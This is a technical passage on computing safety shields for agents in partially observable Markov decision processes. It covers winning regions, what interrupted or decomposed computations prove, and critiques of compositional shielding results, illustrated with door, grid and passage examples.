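$$W_{k+1}=\{B\in W_0 : \mathrm{Post}(B,a)\subseteq W_k\text{ for some action }a\}$$

A support $B$ is in $W_k$ exactly when some policy starting from $B$ is certain to avoid harm for $k$ steps. The proof is by induction on $k$. For $k=0$ there is nothing to show. Suppose the claim holds for $k$, and let $B$ be in $W_{k+1}$. The agent can take the action $a$ from the definition, see which support results, and follow the policy that keeps it safe from there for $k$ more steps. Conversely, suppose a policy is safe from $B$ for $k+1$ steps, and let $a$ be an action it may take first. Whatever the agent observes next, the rest of the policy must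 be safe for $k$ steps from every state that is still possible. So every support in $\mathrm{Post}(B,a)$ is in $W_k$, and $B$ is in $W_{k+1}$.

After one round, P2's place on the list therefore shows that the agent can avoid the crash for one more step. It would be false to conclude that the agent is safe from then on.

Deletions, by contrast, are final. If the program deletes a support in round $k$, no policy can be certain to avoid harm for $k$ steps from that support. So if a shrinking run is interrupted after the starting support has been deleted, it has still proved that no policy can guarantee safety from there.

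Surviving many rounds is poor evidence that a support will survive the rest. Without the action #, the ten-loop model with 131 states described above has some runs that lead to a situation in which every remaining action might be fatal, but only after about 6.5 billion steps. So the program keeps the starting support on the list for about 6.5 billion rounds before deleting it.

### Growing from the goal

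The incremental algorithm of Junges and colleagues gradually extends a winning region, recording each policy it finds as a shortcut. By their Theorem 2, it computes a productive winning region in every iteration. It is therefore an "anytime" algorithm, meaning that one can stop it after any iteration and use the region it has built so far.

The theorem holds because each solver answer is a complete policy that leads either to the goal or to supports from which the algorithm already has a winning policy. Following the new policy and then the old one is a winning strategy, so the new supports belong in the region whatever the algorithm does later. Junges and colleagues state the theorem for a simple version of the algorithm. The faster version they timed adds supports only through the same kind of solver answer or through graph searches, so the same argument should cover it.

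"Winning" describes the supports one at a time. Each has some winning policy, but that policy may pass through supports that are missing from the region, and a shield would block it there. Two further properties deal with this:

- A region $W$ is deadlock-free if every support $B$ in $W$ has an action $a$ with $\mathrm{Post}(B,a)\subseteq W$.
- It is productive if, from every support in $W$, some finite sequence of such actions can lead to the goal without leaving $W$.

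Without the first property, the shield can leave the agent with no allowed action, as happened earlier with the region containing only {L,R} and the goal. The region containing {L,R}, {L} and {R}, but not the goal, shows why the second property matters. All three supports are winning, and listening always keeps the agent inside the region, so the region is deadlock-free. But opening a door leads out of the region, so the shield blocks both doors and the agent listens forever. Junges and colleagues note that a deadlock-free region is enough if the task is only to avoid harm.

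The definition of "productive" is slightly too weak, though, for the same reason the silent-R example went wrong. In that example, listening can return "left" when the state is L but always returns silence when it is R. Suppose the agent can also fetch a lamp from a cupboard, and the lamp reveals the state. {L,R} is now winning, because the agent can fetch the lamp, look, and open the correct door. A partial region might contain {L,R}, {L}, {R} and the goal, but not the support in which the agent stands at the cupboard. Every entry is winning. The region is also productive by the definition, since listening can lead from {L,R} to {L} and from there to the goal. But the shield blocks the walk to the cupboard because it leaves the region, so if the true state is R, the agent keeps listening forever and hears nothing.

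The fix is to require a path to the goal from each individual state in each support, using only actions that stay in the region. The regions the algorithm finds meet this stronger condition because the solver's formula gives a rank to every state, not just every support. Anyone who later shrinks such a region, for instance to save memory, would have to check the condition again. In the cupboard example, the shield still prevents every crash, and only the guarantee of reaching the goal fails.

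### Growing when there is no goal

If the agent only has to avoid harm, a growing run has no goal to start from, so it must start from a set in which the agent can already stay safe forever. One such set is {L,R}, {L} and {R}, where the agent stays safe by always listening.

Control theorists have long worked with both directions, in systems where the controller sees the state but disturbances push it around. Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, call them "outside-in" and "inside-out". Both repeat the same operation. $\mathrm{Pre}(C)$ is the set of states from which some permitted control input keeps the next state in $C$, whatever the disturbance. A controller can stay in $C$ forever exactly when

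$$C\subseteq \mathrm{Pre}(C)$$

An inside-out run starts from a set that passes this test, and every later set passes it too. An outside-in run starts from everything the constraints permit, and its sets may fail the test until the run converges. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) describes these intermediate sets as "not very useful" for control.

Growing also has a weakness, because it can stop before it has found the whole region. Liu and Ozay show this with a one-dimensional system. In a numerical example, the state halves at every step, the controller can then move it by up to 0.4, and a disturbance moves it by up to 1. The state must stay between −5 and 5, and the controller can keep it there from any starting point in that range. An inside-out run that starts from the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 adds nothing and stops. If the run starts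 from −1.3 to 1.3, its upper end grows to 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8 and 4.4, then reaches 5 in the sixth round. Both runs are sound throughout, but the first finds less than a quarter of the true region.

For linear systems with convex constraints, Liu and Ozay prove that a start like the second one is always good enough. If some later set contains the starting set in its interior, the sets approach the maximal one exponentially fast, which limits how much of it an early stop can miss. Junges and colleagues prove no such rate for POMDPs, and their algorithm can also finish without finding the whole maximal region.

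An interrupted outside-in run is sometimes usable if the constraints have some slack. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) derives a set from such a run. The controller can keep the system inside this set, but the set may extend past the constraints by a chosen distance $\delta$. This suits a robot that has to keep roughly a metre from a wall. It doesn't help with the two doors, because any violation there is a full crash.

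### Why exact algorithms use both directions

An exact algorithm for reach-avoid can't simply grow a region by adding a support when some action leads only to supports already in it. This rule finds only supports from which the agent is certain to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps, whereas an almost-sure guarantee allows the agent to keep trying. With version 1 of the two doors, the rule adds {L} and {R} and then gets stuck, because listening at {L,R} may give silence and leave the agent at {L,R}, which isn't in the region yet.

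So the algorithm has to let the agent remain where it is as long as it has a chance of progress, which means knowing where the agent can safely remain. The usual solution is to nest one computation inside another. An outer set $X$ holds the supports in which the agent may remain, and starts with everything that contains no crash state. Inside it, a set $Y$ grows from the goal:

$$Y_{j+1}=Y_j\cup\{B\in X : \mathrm{Post}(B,a)\subseteq X\text{ and }\mathrm{Post}(B,a)\cap Y_j\neq\varnothing\text{ for some }a\}$$

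When $Y$ stops growing, it replaces $X$, and the inner computation starts again from the goal. $X$ shrinks until a whole round leaves it unchanged. To handle cases like silent R, the inner computation must also track a path for each state in a support. The pruning of the support graph described above has the same structure.

The outer computation shrinks, so stopping early carries the same risk as stopping any shrinking run, even if the part running at the time was growing. If we add side exits to the passage, so that walking on from P1 or P2 takes the agent to the goal half the time, an agent that enters at P1 crashes with probability 1/4. P3 drops out in the first outer round, but P1 and P2 stay because each has a path to the goal. P2 drops out in the second round and P1 in the third.

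If the run stops even earlier, after a single step of the first inner computation, $Y$ contains the goal, {L}, {R}, P1 and P2. P1 and P2 are not winning, and {L,R}, which is winning, is missing. $Y$ is therefore neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation of the winning set, so membership in it proves nothing.

Junges and colleagues avoid the outer loop by giving both tasks to the solver at once. The variables $C_s$ describe a set that the policy never leaves except to take a recorded shortcut, and the ranks describe progress inside it. A solution completes both tasks, so no later round can invalidate it. Working from above would be much harder for a solver, because it has to rule out every policy to delete a support but only has to find one winning policy to add one. Junges and colleagues point out that there are doubly exponentially many policies.

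### What each ending permits one to say

| How the run ended | What one may say | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact run reached its fixed point | The region is maximal, and no support outside it is winning | Nothing about this model |
| Growing run stopped, or found nothing more to add | Every support in the region is winning | Whether supports outside it are winning |
| Shrinking run stopped after $k$ rounds | The agent can avoid harm for $k$ steps from every support left, and no deleted support is winning | What happens after step $k$ |
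| Nested run stopped | Supports deleted in a completed outer round are not winning | Whether any remaining support is winning |
| Solver answered "satisfiable" | The policy it found is winning | Whether other starting points are winning |
| Solver answered "unsatisfiable" under a memory or length bound | No policy within the bounds is winning | Whether a policy beyond them is |
| Solver answered "unknown" | Nothing new | Everything in the question |
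| Memory ran out | Whatever the program had proved and saved before | Everything else |

The table assumes that the model is right and the software has no bugs. It also distinguishes "we found no guarantee" from "no guarantee exists", which are easy to confuse. For example, in experiments by Junges and colleagues, the older SAT method, with its bounds fixed in advance, found no policy for eight of the twelve problems, but the incremental algorithm found one for each of the eight.

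A claim that no guarantee exists needs its own proof. This can come from a finished exact computation, a shrinking computation that has deleted the starting support, or an argument that even an agent that could see the state would fail. One can also run a growing computation alongside a shrinking one. A winning policy exists if the starting support is in the growing region, and none exists if it has left the shrinking region. Otherwise, the question remains open.

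SMT solvers such as Z3 regularly return "unknown", often because they have hit a limit on time or memory. This is dangerous because the program has to act on the answer. The incremental algorithm keeps looping as long as the solver finds another policy. If the code treats "unknown" as "unsatisfiable", the loop ends and the program reports that there was nothing more to find, which has not been proved. The region is still sound, so the error is on the cautious side.

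The same mistake could kill someone when the solver is searching for a failure instead of a safe policy. Many verification tools have the solver search for a crash and treat "unsatisfiable" as proof of safety. If a program reads "unknown" as "unsatisfiable", it reports a guarantee that nobody has proved. Before interpreting a missing answer, readers therefore need to check whether the solver was looking for a safe policy or a failure.

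When a program runs out of memory, only the results it has already saved survive. The incremental algorithm can save its region after every iteration. The decision-diagram method gave no region when it ran out of memory on Obstacle(8) and Refuel(7,7). A program can still use a half-built support graph if it counts every unexplored support as a crash and then prunes as usual. The remaining supports are winning, because further exploration can only replace assumed crashes with better outcomes. Counting unexplored supports as safe could instead label losing supports as winning. The results table in the compositional study by Carr and colleagues marks time-outs only as "TO", so readers can't tell whether a usable region existed when time ran out.

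### What a partial region costs

A sound partial region can still be too small to be useful, because the anytime theorem guarantees that every entry is correct but not that there are many. The first solver call on Evade(7,2) was so slow that a nine-minute limit would have left the algorithm with only what its initial graph searches found.

A region that does cover the start may leave the agent little freedom. Junges and colleagues recorded the size of the region when it first covered the start, and again when the algorithm found nothing new:

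| Problem | Supports when the start is first covered | Supports when nothing new turns up | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade(7,2) | $1.0\times10^{11}$ | $4.2\times10^{11}$ | 4 |
| Rocks(4) | $4.4\times10^{4}$ | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 8 |
| Refuel(7,7) | $3.7\times10^{4}$ | $2.1\times10^{8}$ | 5,700 |
| Obstacle(8) | $4.5\times10^{9}$ | $3.8\times10^{14}$ | 84,000 |
| Avoid(7,4) | $6.9\times10^{10}$ | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 4.2 million |
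| Rocks(6) | $1.8\times10^{13}$ | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 4.3 trillion |

The largest factors are less dramatic than they look, because the count includes every subset of a winning support and so doubles with each state added to that support. The growth in Rocks(6) is what would result if the largest winning support grew from 44 states to 86. The agent may also never encounter many of these supports while running. A better measure would be the share of available actions that the shield allows along the agent's actual route. Junges and colleagues do report that, in simulations of randomly moving agents, the larger regions gave the agent more freedom to move.

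A shield can reduce a learning agent's reward by keeping it out of the part of the world where the best policy lies. Carr and colleagues, studying shielded reinforcement learning, argue that even an overly protective shield is useful at the start of training. They trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then phased it out. Averaged over six tasks, these agents broke the safety rule 27 times during training, compared with 3,153 times for agents that never had a shield and zero for agents that kept it. They still broke it five times afterwards. This may be acceptable when violations are undesirable but tolerable, but the formal guarantee ends when the shield is removed. The experiment also didn't use deliberately undersized regions, so it only indirectly supports using a region from an interrupted run.

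### If the region leaves out the start

For a single mission with a fixed start and no tolerance for harm, a partial region is worthless if it doesn't contain the belief from which the agent has to start. It doesn't show that the agent can start safely, no matter how many other supports are winning.

But people can often direct the search at the initial state, as Junges and colleagues did when they asked for a policy from that state first. On Avoid(7,4) this took 40 seconds, while the full run took 745. People can also give the agent more information before it starts. If {L} and {R} are in the region but {L,R} is not, it is enough to tell the agent whether it is in L or R.

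Another option is to combine two regions. In version 1, a deadlock-free region for avoidance alone can consist of {L,R}, {L} and {R}, where the agent may listen but not open a door. A productive region that was cut short may contain only {L}, {R} and the goal. An agent that starts under the first shield and switches to the second once it hears an answer never crashes, and it reaches the goal with probability one. The agent can switch only when the tracked support is in the second region, and until then it relies on the first region's guarantee.

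If the task tolerates some risk, a winning region that doesn't contain the start can also give a lower bound on the probability of success. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses part of a winning region this way. Its planner looks for actions that lead to a belief with as much probability as possible on a single winning support, then follows that support's policy. In version 2 of the two doors, where each answer is right 85% of the time, even the maximal region leaves out {L,R}. But after one "left", the belief puts 0.85 on L, so opening the left door succeeds with at least that probability. One can't add the 0.15 on R to make success certain, because {L} and {R} require opening different doors.

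In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes five moves and reaches a belief that assigns probability 0.8 to a winning state and 0.2 to a forbidden one. The planner can then certify a success probability of 0.8. This is a much weaker guarantee than a shield provides, because in the other 20% of cases the agent has already broken the safety rule.

A low bound from such a planner doesn't show that no policy can do better. Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks in a 120 by 120 grid. The first was to avoid traps and reach a target once, and the second was to avoid traps and reach the target again and again. Any run that completes the second task also completes the first, so the best policy for the first must succeed at least as often. Yet the planner reported a bound of 0.000 for the first and 0.058 for the second. Zhou and colleagues attribute such reversals to the larger model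 that the first task produces, which needs more simulations and a deeper search.

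## Can the model be split up without losing the guarantee?

An alternative to stopping a long computation early is to split the model into parts, compute a winning region for each, and combine the results. This can take much less work, since a model with 60 lookalike states has about $10^{18}$ supports, while four parts with 15 of those states each have 131,068 in total.

Splitting the model reduces the work because no part contains the supports that span two parts or models what happens after the agent leaves it. Proofs about the parts carry over to the whole model only if something makes up for both omissions.

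### Working back from the goal, room by room

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) splits a model by location. In its example, a robot must cross a six-by-six grid with four rooms, from the top-left corner to a flag in the bottom-right corner, while avoiding four obstacles. Each move takes the robot one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Its sensors are noisy, so it may not know exactly where it is.

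Each room becomes a submodel. The one for the top-left room has the room's nine cells and four exit cells, which are the cells outside the room where a move from inside can end. The exit cells are absorbing, meaning that a robot that enters one stays there for the rest of that submodel. The algorithm then works outwards from the flag:

1. Give each room the real goal cells it contains as its local goals. Only the bottom-right room has one.
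2. Compute a winning region for that room with the incremental algorithm of Junges and colleagues, and put its neighbours in a queue.
3. Take a room from the queue. If some of its exit cells are in the neighbour's winning region, add them to the room's local goals and compute the room's region again.
4. Whenever a room's local goals have grown, put its own neighbours in the queue. Stop when the queue is empty.

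In the example, the bottom-right room's region contains two exit cells of the top-right room. These cells become the top-right room's local goals, and the algorithm can then compute a region there.

The union of these regions is a productive winning region of the whole model (Lemma 1 of the paper). The proof joins paths across rooms. From any support in a room's region, some path leads to the room's local goals without leaving the region. Those goals are either real goals or part of a neighbouring room's region, where another path begins. The agent continues this way until it reaches a real goal.

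This computation expands the winning region room by room rather than support by support. An exit counts as a goal only once the neighbouring room's winning region contains it, so stopping before the queue is empty may miss some winning supports but cannot add losing ones.

### What the lemma needs at the borders

The proof's step from one room to the next is not careful enough, because local goals are sets of cells but winning regions are sets of supports. Suppose a hall leads into the room with the two doors, the agent can't listen, and it arrives in L or R without knowing which. The door room's winning region contains {L} and {R}. If the algorithm makes both L and R local goals of the hall, it will report that the agent can win from the hall. But the agent arrives with the support {L,R}, from which every action risks a crash.

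This can be repaired by adding a set of exit cells only if the neighbour's region contains that whole set as a single support. Every subset of it is then winning too, so it doesn't matter which of the cells the agent may be in when it arrives. The paper's description of the update step is imprecise enough to allow this reading.

The agent may also be unsure whether it has left the room. In the paper's example, a robot in one of two cells near a door moves east and may then be in any of three cells, one in the old room and two in the next. In the submodel, the robot stays put if it has left, while the policy keeps choosing actions in case it is still inside. In the real grid, the next action moves the robot in either case. The local proof therefore carries over directly only if the robot's observations always reveal which room it is in. Otherwise, a separate proof has to cover the supports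 that include cells from more than one room.

These errors wouldn't steer the robot straight into an obstacle, because the shield allows an action only if every resulting support is in one of the regions, and those supports contain no forbidden cells. But the shield could end up blocking every action.

### A winning cell that splitting loses

A sound combined region can still be smaller than the one an unsplit computation would find. Sheng and colleagues show this with a second grid. The fourth cell in the top row lies just inside the top-right room. The sixth cell of that row contains an obstacle, and so does the cell directly below the fourth. From the fourth cell, moving east hits an obstacle with probability 0.2 and moving south hits one with probability 0.8.

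If the robot can tell these cells apart, it can win by going back west to the third cell. From there, a move east takes it to the fourth cell with probability 0.8 and to the fifth, which is winning, with probability 0.2. If it lands in the fourth cell, it can go back and try again. It succeeds with probability one and needs five attempts on average.

This loop crosses the border between the rooms. The fourth cell is winning only if the second and third are, because a move west may end in either. But the top-left room's computation can't prove those cells are winning until the fourth cell is one of its goals. Each room's region can grow only after the other's does, so the algorithm leaves out all three cells. The simple growing rule got stuck in the same way on {L,R} in version 1 of the two doors.

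The loss depends on where the border lies. If the top-left submodel contained the fourth cell as an ordinary cell, the whole loop would lie inside one part and the computation would find it. Overlap makes each part larger, but it can recover winning supports that would be lost if the parts were disjoint.

### Split and unsplit regions under a time limit

Sheng and colleagues tested both approaches on nine models, with a limit of one hour for computing a winning region. They used the regions to shield POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. These are six of the nine models:

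| Model | States | Unsplit region finished | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | Unsafe visits per run, split shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | yes | 1.9 | 0 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | yes | 40.0 | 0 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | no | 192.1 | 0 |
| Rocksample(6,3) | 4,157 | yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Rocksample(8,4) | 37,000 | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rocksample(9,6) | 1.2 million | no | 1.9 | 0 |

The split computation finished on all nine models, including the one with 1.2 million states. The unsplit computation failed on a Refuel model with 1,081 states but finished on a Rocksample model with 4,157, so the number of states was again a poor predictor of whether it would finish. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure on Refuel, which had too many reachable supports for a method that lists them all.

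The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unsplit method. The results table has blanks where that method timed out, but its underlying algorithm produces a valid region after every iteration. Sheng and colleagues required it to run until it found nothing new. A partial region saved after an hour might have covered the robot's starting point, and it would have been interesting to see how a shield built on that region performed.

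Each figure for unsafe visits is an average over ten runs. Ten safe runs would be quite likely even if the robot failed in a tenth of all runs, and they rule out only failure rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling all 180 runs with split shields lowers that to 1.7%, if one assumes the same rate on every model. The zeros therefore illustrate the guarantee but can't establish it. That takes the lemma, along with its conditions at the borders. (The planner also used a sample of states in place of the exact support, which the lemma doesn't cover.)

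Staying safe didn't always mean reaching the target. On Refuel(12,8), where the robot gains 1,000 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each move, it averaged −248 when the planner applied the split shield only to its immediate choice of action. The robot must have reached the target rarely, if at all. When the planner also applied the shield inside its simulations, the average rose to 934.

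### Intersecting local shields

In their study of compositional shields, Carr and colleagues compute all the local shields independently, so they can run the computations in parallel, whereas in Sheng and colleagues' method the computation for each room needs its neighbours' results first. As in that method, each part consists of its own states $S_i$ and absorbing exit states, which are the states outside $S_i$ that the agent can reach from $S_i$ in one step. An exit state counts as harmful only if it is itself a forbidden state.

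At run time, the agent divides its support $B$ among the parts. Each local shield $\nu_i$ lists the actions it allows for its own piece, and the agent may take only actions that are on every list:

$$\nu(B)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\nu_i(B\cap S_i)$$

This method can handle a support that spans several parts, unlike a method that looks for the whole support in one region. In version 1 of the two doors, where listening sometimes reveals the state, we can put L and R in separate parts. The shield for L allows listening and the left door, and the shield for R allows listening and the right door. If the agent doesn't know which state it is in, it can only take actions that both shields allow. The only such action is listening, which is also the only action the full shield allows.

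Theorem 1 of the paper covers avoidance and has two conditions:

- The parts together cover every state of the model.
- If the agent can start in a state, that state is a possible starting state in each part that contains it.

The theorem guarantees that no run the combined shield permits enters a forbidden state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Some part always contains the true state, and that part's shield has ruled out every action that could lead from that state to a forbidden one.

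This also requires each local shield to receive the right piece of the support. A shield that tracks the agent using only its own states can miss the agent's arrival from a neighboring part of the model. It is safer to track the support over the whole model, which takes little computation, and then divide it among the shields.

### How much larger are the models?

Carr and colleagues allowed $10^5$ seconds for each computation, which is nearly 28 hours. On Obstacle, they split the grid into quadrants:

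| Model | States, whole | Time, whole | States per part | Time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 18 s | 37 | 5 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |

Splitting clearly helps on every model except the smallest. However, the sizes of the full models don't support Carr and colleagues' claim that their method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other approaches can. The largest model solved grew from 257 to 401 states on Obstacle, a factor of 1.6, and from 1,201 to 4,609 on Refuel, a factor of 3.8. On Intercept, where the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes, it grew from 9,690 to 49,235 states, a factor of 5.1.

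Evade is harder to judge. The method solved Evade(16,2), but the table doesn't give its full size because the whole model exceeded the time limit. If the size grows with the fourth power of the grid's side, as the positions of two robots would suggest, the full model has about 107,000 states, about ten times as many as the largest Evade model solved whole.

On one model, Refuel(16,18), splitting reduced the running time by a factor of more than 100, from over 100,000 seconds to 860.

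The Obstacle times also show that splitting the model into a fixed number of parts only postpones the exponential growth. The four parts of Obstacle(16) have 101 states each and took 376 seconds each on average, not far from the 598 seconds for the whole of Obstacle(10), which also has 101 states. The quadrants grow with the grid, so limiting the time would require keeping the parts at a fixed size and using more of them, which creates more borders.

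### Entering a part with no way out

Theorem 1 holds even for a shield that permits nothing, because no permitted run can then enter a forbidden state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) ruled this out by requiring a correct shield to always offer at least one action. They give the example of a car that is heading towards a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge.

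Suppose the road is split into two stretches, each with its own shield. In the model of the first stretch, reaching the start of the second is safe at any speed, so the first shield allows the car to leave at full speed. By the time the second shield takes over, no action can keep the car safe.

The earlier example of the archway and the one-way passage to a crash shows that this can happen under the theorem's conditions. Suppose the room with the two doors is one part and the passage is another. The parts cover every state, and the agent starts in the room, so both conditions hold. P1, the first cell of the passage, isn't a forbidden state, so the room's shield allows the archway. Every action at P1 leads towards the crash, so the passage's shield blocks them all. But the agent can't stand still in this model, so it crashes anyway.

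Carr and colleagues describe the absorbing exits as a conservative over-approximation. The approximation is conservative in that each part includes every state the agent may step to, but it is optimistic about what happens after an exit, because an agent in a harmless absorbing state is safe forever. An unfinished support graph has the same problem if its unexplored supports are counted as safe. Counting every exit as a crash would be sound, but it would confine the agent to the part where it started.

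An agent can also run out of actions when every local shield allows some, because the shields may not allow any of the same ones. If the agent can't listen at the two doors, the shield for L allows only the left door and the shield for R only the right one. Splitting a task by requirement can cause the same problem. Carr and colleagues list separating fuel from collisions as a possible decomposition, but the fuel shield may allow a rover only the road to the charger while the collision shield blocks that road.

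*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for several requirements on a graph that the agents can see. The method intersects the sets of safe moves, and the paper proves that the intersection is never empty under an assumption called mutual safety closure. It requires that whenever the path so far can be continued to meet each requirement separately, some continuation meets them all. The rover near the charger violates this assumption.

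### Reaching the goal through several parts

Theorem 1 doesn't cover reaching the goal. For that, Carr and colleagues use a graph of how the parts connect. If a part doesn't contain the real goal, its local goals are exits towards a neighbour that either contains the goal or leads to a part that does. The paper's pseudocode, however, makes all of the part's exits local goals.

A connection means that the agent can enter the next part, but doesn't guarantee that it can win from there. For example, in the version of the passage with side exits to the goal, an agent that enters at P1 crashes with probability 1/4. If the passage and the goal form one part, the connection graph makes P1 a local goal of the room, so the room's shield treats entering P1 as success.

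If all exits count as goals, success can become circular. For example, if two rooms are connected by a door and have no other exits, an agent in either room can reach its local goal with probability one. Both local computations succeed, but the agent can walk back and forth forever.

In experiments, Carr and colleagues recorded no safety violations with either kind of shield. During training, agents with a single shield for the whole model succeeded in 90% of runs and agents with local shields in 75%. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that local shields are less effective at getting a learning agent to the goal. After training, both kinds of agent succeeded in 95% of runs. One can't tell from a count of violations whether an agent ever ran out of permitted actions.

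### When local proofs add up

For reach-avoid, the program may add a support $B$ to a part's winning region only if some policy starting from $B$ avoids all harm and, with probability one, reaches either a real goal or an exit support already proved winning in a neighbour's region. The agent must also be able to tell when it has reached such an exit support, so that it can switch to the neighbour's policy.

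The proof uses the order in which the program added the supports. Each time the agent moves into another part, it arrives in a support that the program added earlier. This can happen only finitely many times before the agent reaches a support whose policy leads to a real goal. Two parts may still rely on each other, as long as each new support depends only on older ones.

Avoidance alone doesn't need an order, because walking back and forth forever is safe. The combined region $W$ only needs to contain no support with a forbidden state, be deadlock-free in the whole model, and include every mixed support that the agent can encounter under the shield. In the example of the room and the passage, $W$ isn't deadlock-free if it contains P1, because no action from P1 stays inside $W$. If the program removes P1 from $W$, the shield blocks the archway.

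One can also guarantee safe entry by fixing the entry points in advance. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) requires each subsystem to reach its target success probability from every entry condition, although in practice it estimates those probabilities from trial runs. For a shield under partial observability, the equivalent is to prove that each part is winning from the support containing all its entry states. Carr and colleagues add entry states to a part's starting distribution to give the synthesis a starting point, but neither condition of Theorem 1 requires that starting support to be winning. Adding this requirement would close the gap at the borders for an agent that always knows which part it is in.

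Researchers who divide a system among several agents face the same choice between ordered and circular proofs. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) use ordered proofs in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. In a line of cars, each car's shield can assume that the car behind won't hit it, because the program has already computed a shield for that car. They stopped a central computation for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. On a smaller version of the problem, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

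The theorems hold only if the combined shield exists, meaning that there is always at least one action that all the local shields allow. This condition is easier to meet with cars than with the parts of a single agent's world. Each shield restricts only its own car's acceleration, so one shield can't block the last action that another allows.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow circular promises, in which each agent relies on the others' promises. They check all the promises together and require every agent to have at least one allowed action in every remaining situation, which makes the circularity sound for avoidance. The agents can act without a central controller, but the computation is no smaller because the check runs over the whole system's state space. The check also shrinks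 its region from above, so stopping it early carries the same risk as stopping any shrinking run.

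## Can the probability of harm be bounded by exploring only some beliefs?

Winning regions do not help in version 2 of the two doors, where each answer is correct 85% of the time. The support {L,R} is losing there, even though an agent that listens long enough almost never crashes. Proving how rarely it crashes requires calculating with beliefs instead of supports. A POMDP has finitely many supports but usually infinitely many reachable beliefs, so a computation can explore only some of these beliefs and must substitute a number for each one it leaves out.

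The value of a belief is the highest success probability that policies starting from that belief can reach or get arbitrarily close to. In version 2, the value at even odds is 1, although no policy succeeds with probability 1.

Value here counts harm at full weight, no matter how late it occurs. Many planners instead discount the future. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) object in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* that discounting underestimates the chance of harm after many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 500 gets less than a hundredth of its full weight.

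### No algorithm works for every POMDP

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute the best probability of reaching a goal, called the value, for every POMDP, or even approximate it within a fixed error such as 1/3. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) connects this result to 1989 work by Condon and Richard Lipton, which implies that no algorithm can always tell a POMDP with a value above 2/3 from one with a value below 1/3.

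An estimate with an error below 1/6 would settle that question, so no algorithm can guarantee one. The same is true for any fixed error below 1/2. A new task can have the agent play the old one 101 times, with an extra action for ending a play, and count as a win if the agent succeeds in more than half of the plays. If the old task's value is above 2/3, the new task's value is above 0.999, and if the old value is below 1/3, the new one is below 0.001. An estimate with an error of 0.49 would distinguish these cases, and more plays extend the argument to larger errors below 1/2. An error of 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because the answer 1/2 is never further off than that.

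The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all models, but people can still find the value of particular models, as with version 2. The theorem holds only when the number of steps is unlimited. For a fixed number of steps, the tree of possible histories is finite, and a program can compute the exact value by working back from the leaves.

### Staying safe is easier to bound than reaching a goal

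Let $s_n$ be the best probability of avoiding harm for $n$ steps, and $r_n$ the best probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps. Write $s$ and $r$ for the same probabilities without a step limit. Every extra step is another chance to come to harm and another chance to reach the goal, so

$$s_0\ge s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_0\le r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r$$

Both sequences converge to the true probabilities over an unlimited number of steps. If a policy reaches the goal with some probability, nearly all of that probability comes from reaching it within some finite number of steps, so $r_n$ approaches $r$. For safety, let $\bar s(b)$ be the limit of $s_n$ from belief $b$. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one of them keeps the expected value of $\bar s$ at the next belief equal to $\bar s(b)$. An agent that always picks such an action avoids harm for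 $n$ steps with probability at least $\bar s(b)$, for every $n$, so it stays safe forever with at least that probability.

Knowing that $s_n$ converges isn't enough to decide when to stop, because $s_n$ could stay at 0.9 for a million steps and then fall. An algorithm also needs lower bounds on the best safety probability, which finite-state controllers provide. A controller with fixed memory turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, in which a program can calculate the exact probability of staying safe forever, and the best policy does at least as well. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, proved that an algorithm can approximate the best safety probability to any accuracy in every POMDP.

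We can show briefly why controllers get close enough. We can assume that the agent notices harm when it happens, because its actions afterwards make no difference. With $m$ states there are fewer than $2^m$ supports, so if the agent can guarantee safety for $N=2^m$ steps from some support, it can guarantee safety from there forever. We call such a support a refuge.

Some beliefs put at most $1-\delta$ of their probability on any one refuge. For any $N$-step plan, the states from which the plan is certainly safe form a refuge, if there are any. So under such a belief, there is a probability of at least $\delta$ that the true state is one from which the plan can fail, and then it fails with probability at least $p^N$, where $p$ is the smallest positive probability in the model. This risk recurs for as long as the agent holds such beliefs, so with probability one it eventually either comes to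 harm or reaches a belief with more than $1-\delta$ on a single refuge. If it then switches to a controller that treats that refuge as the belief's support, it stays safe with at least the probability that the belief puts on the refuge. Zhou and colleagues' planner relies on a similar switch.

The argument does not yield a practical program. With ten states and $p=0.1$, it guarantees only that an agent outside a refuge has at least a $\delta\times10^{-1024}$ chance of coming to harm in each block of 1,024 steps.

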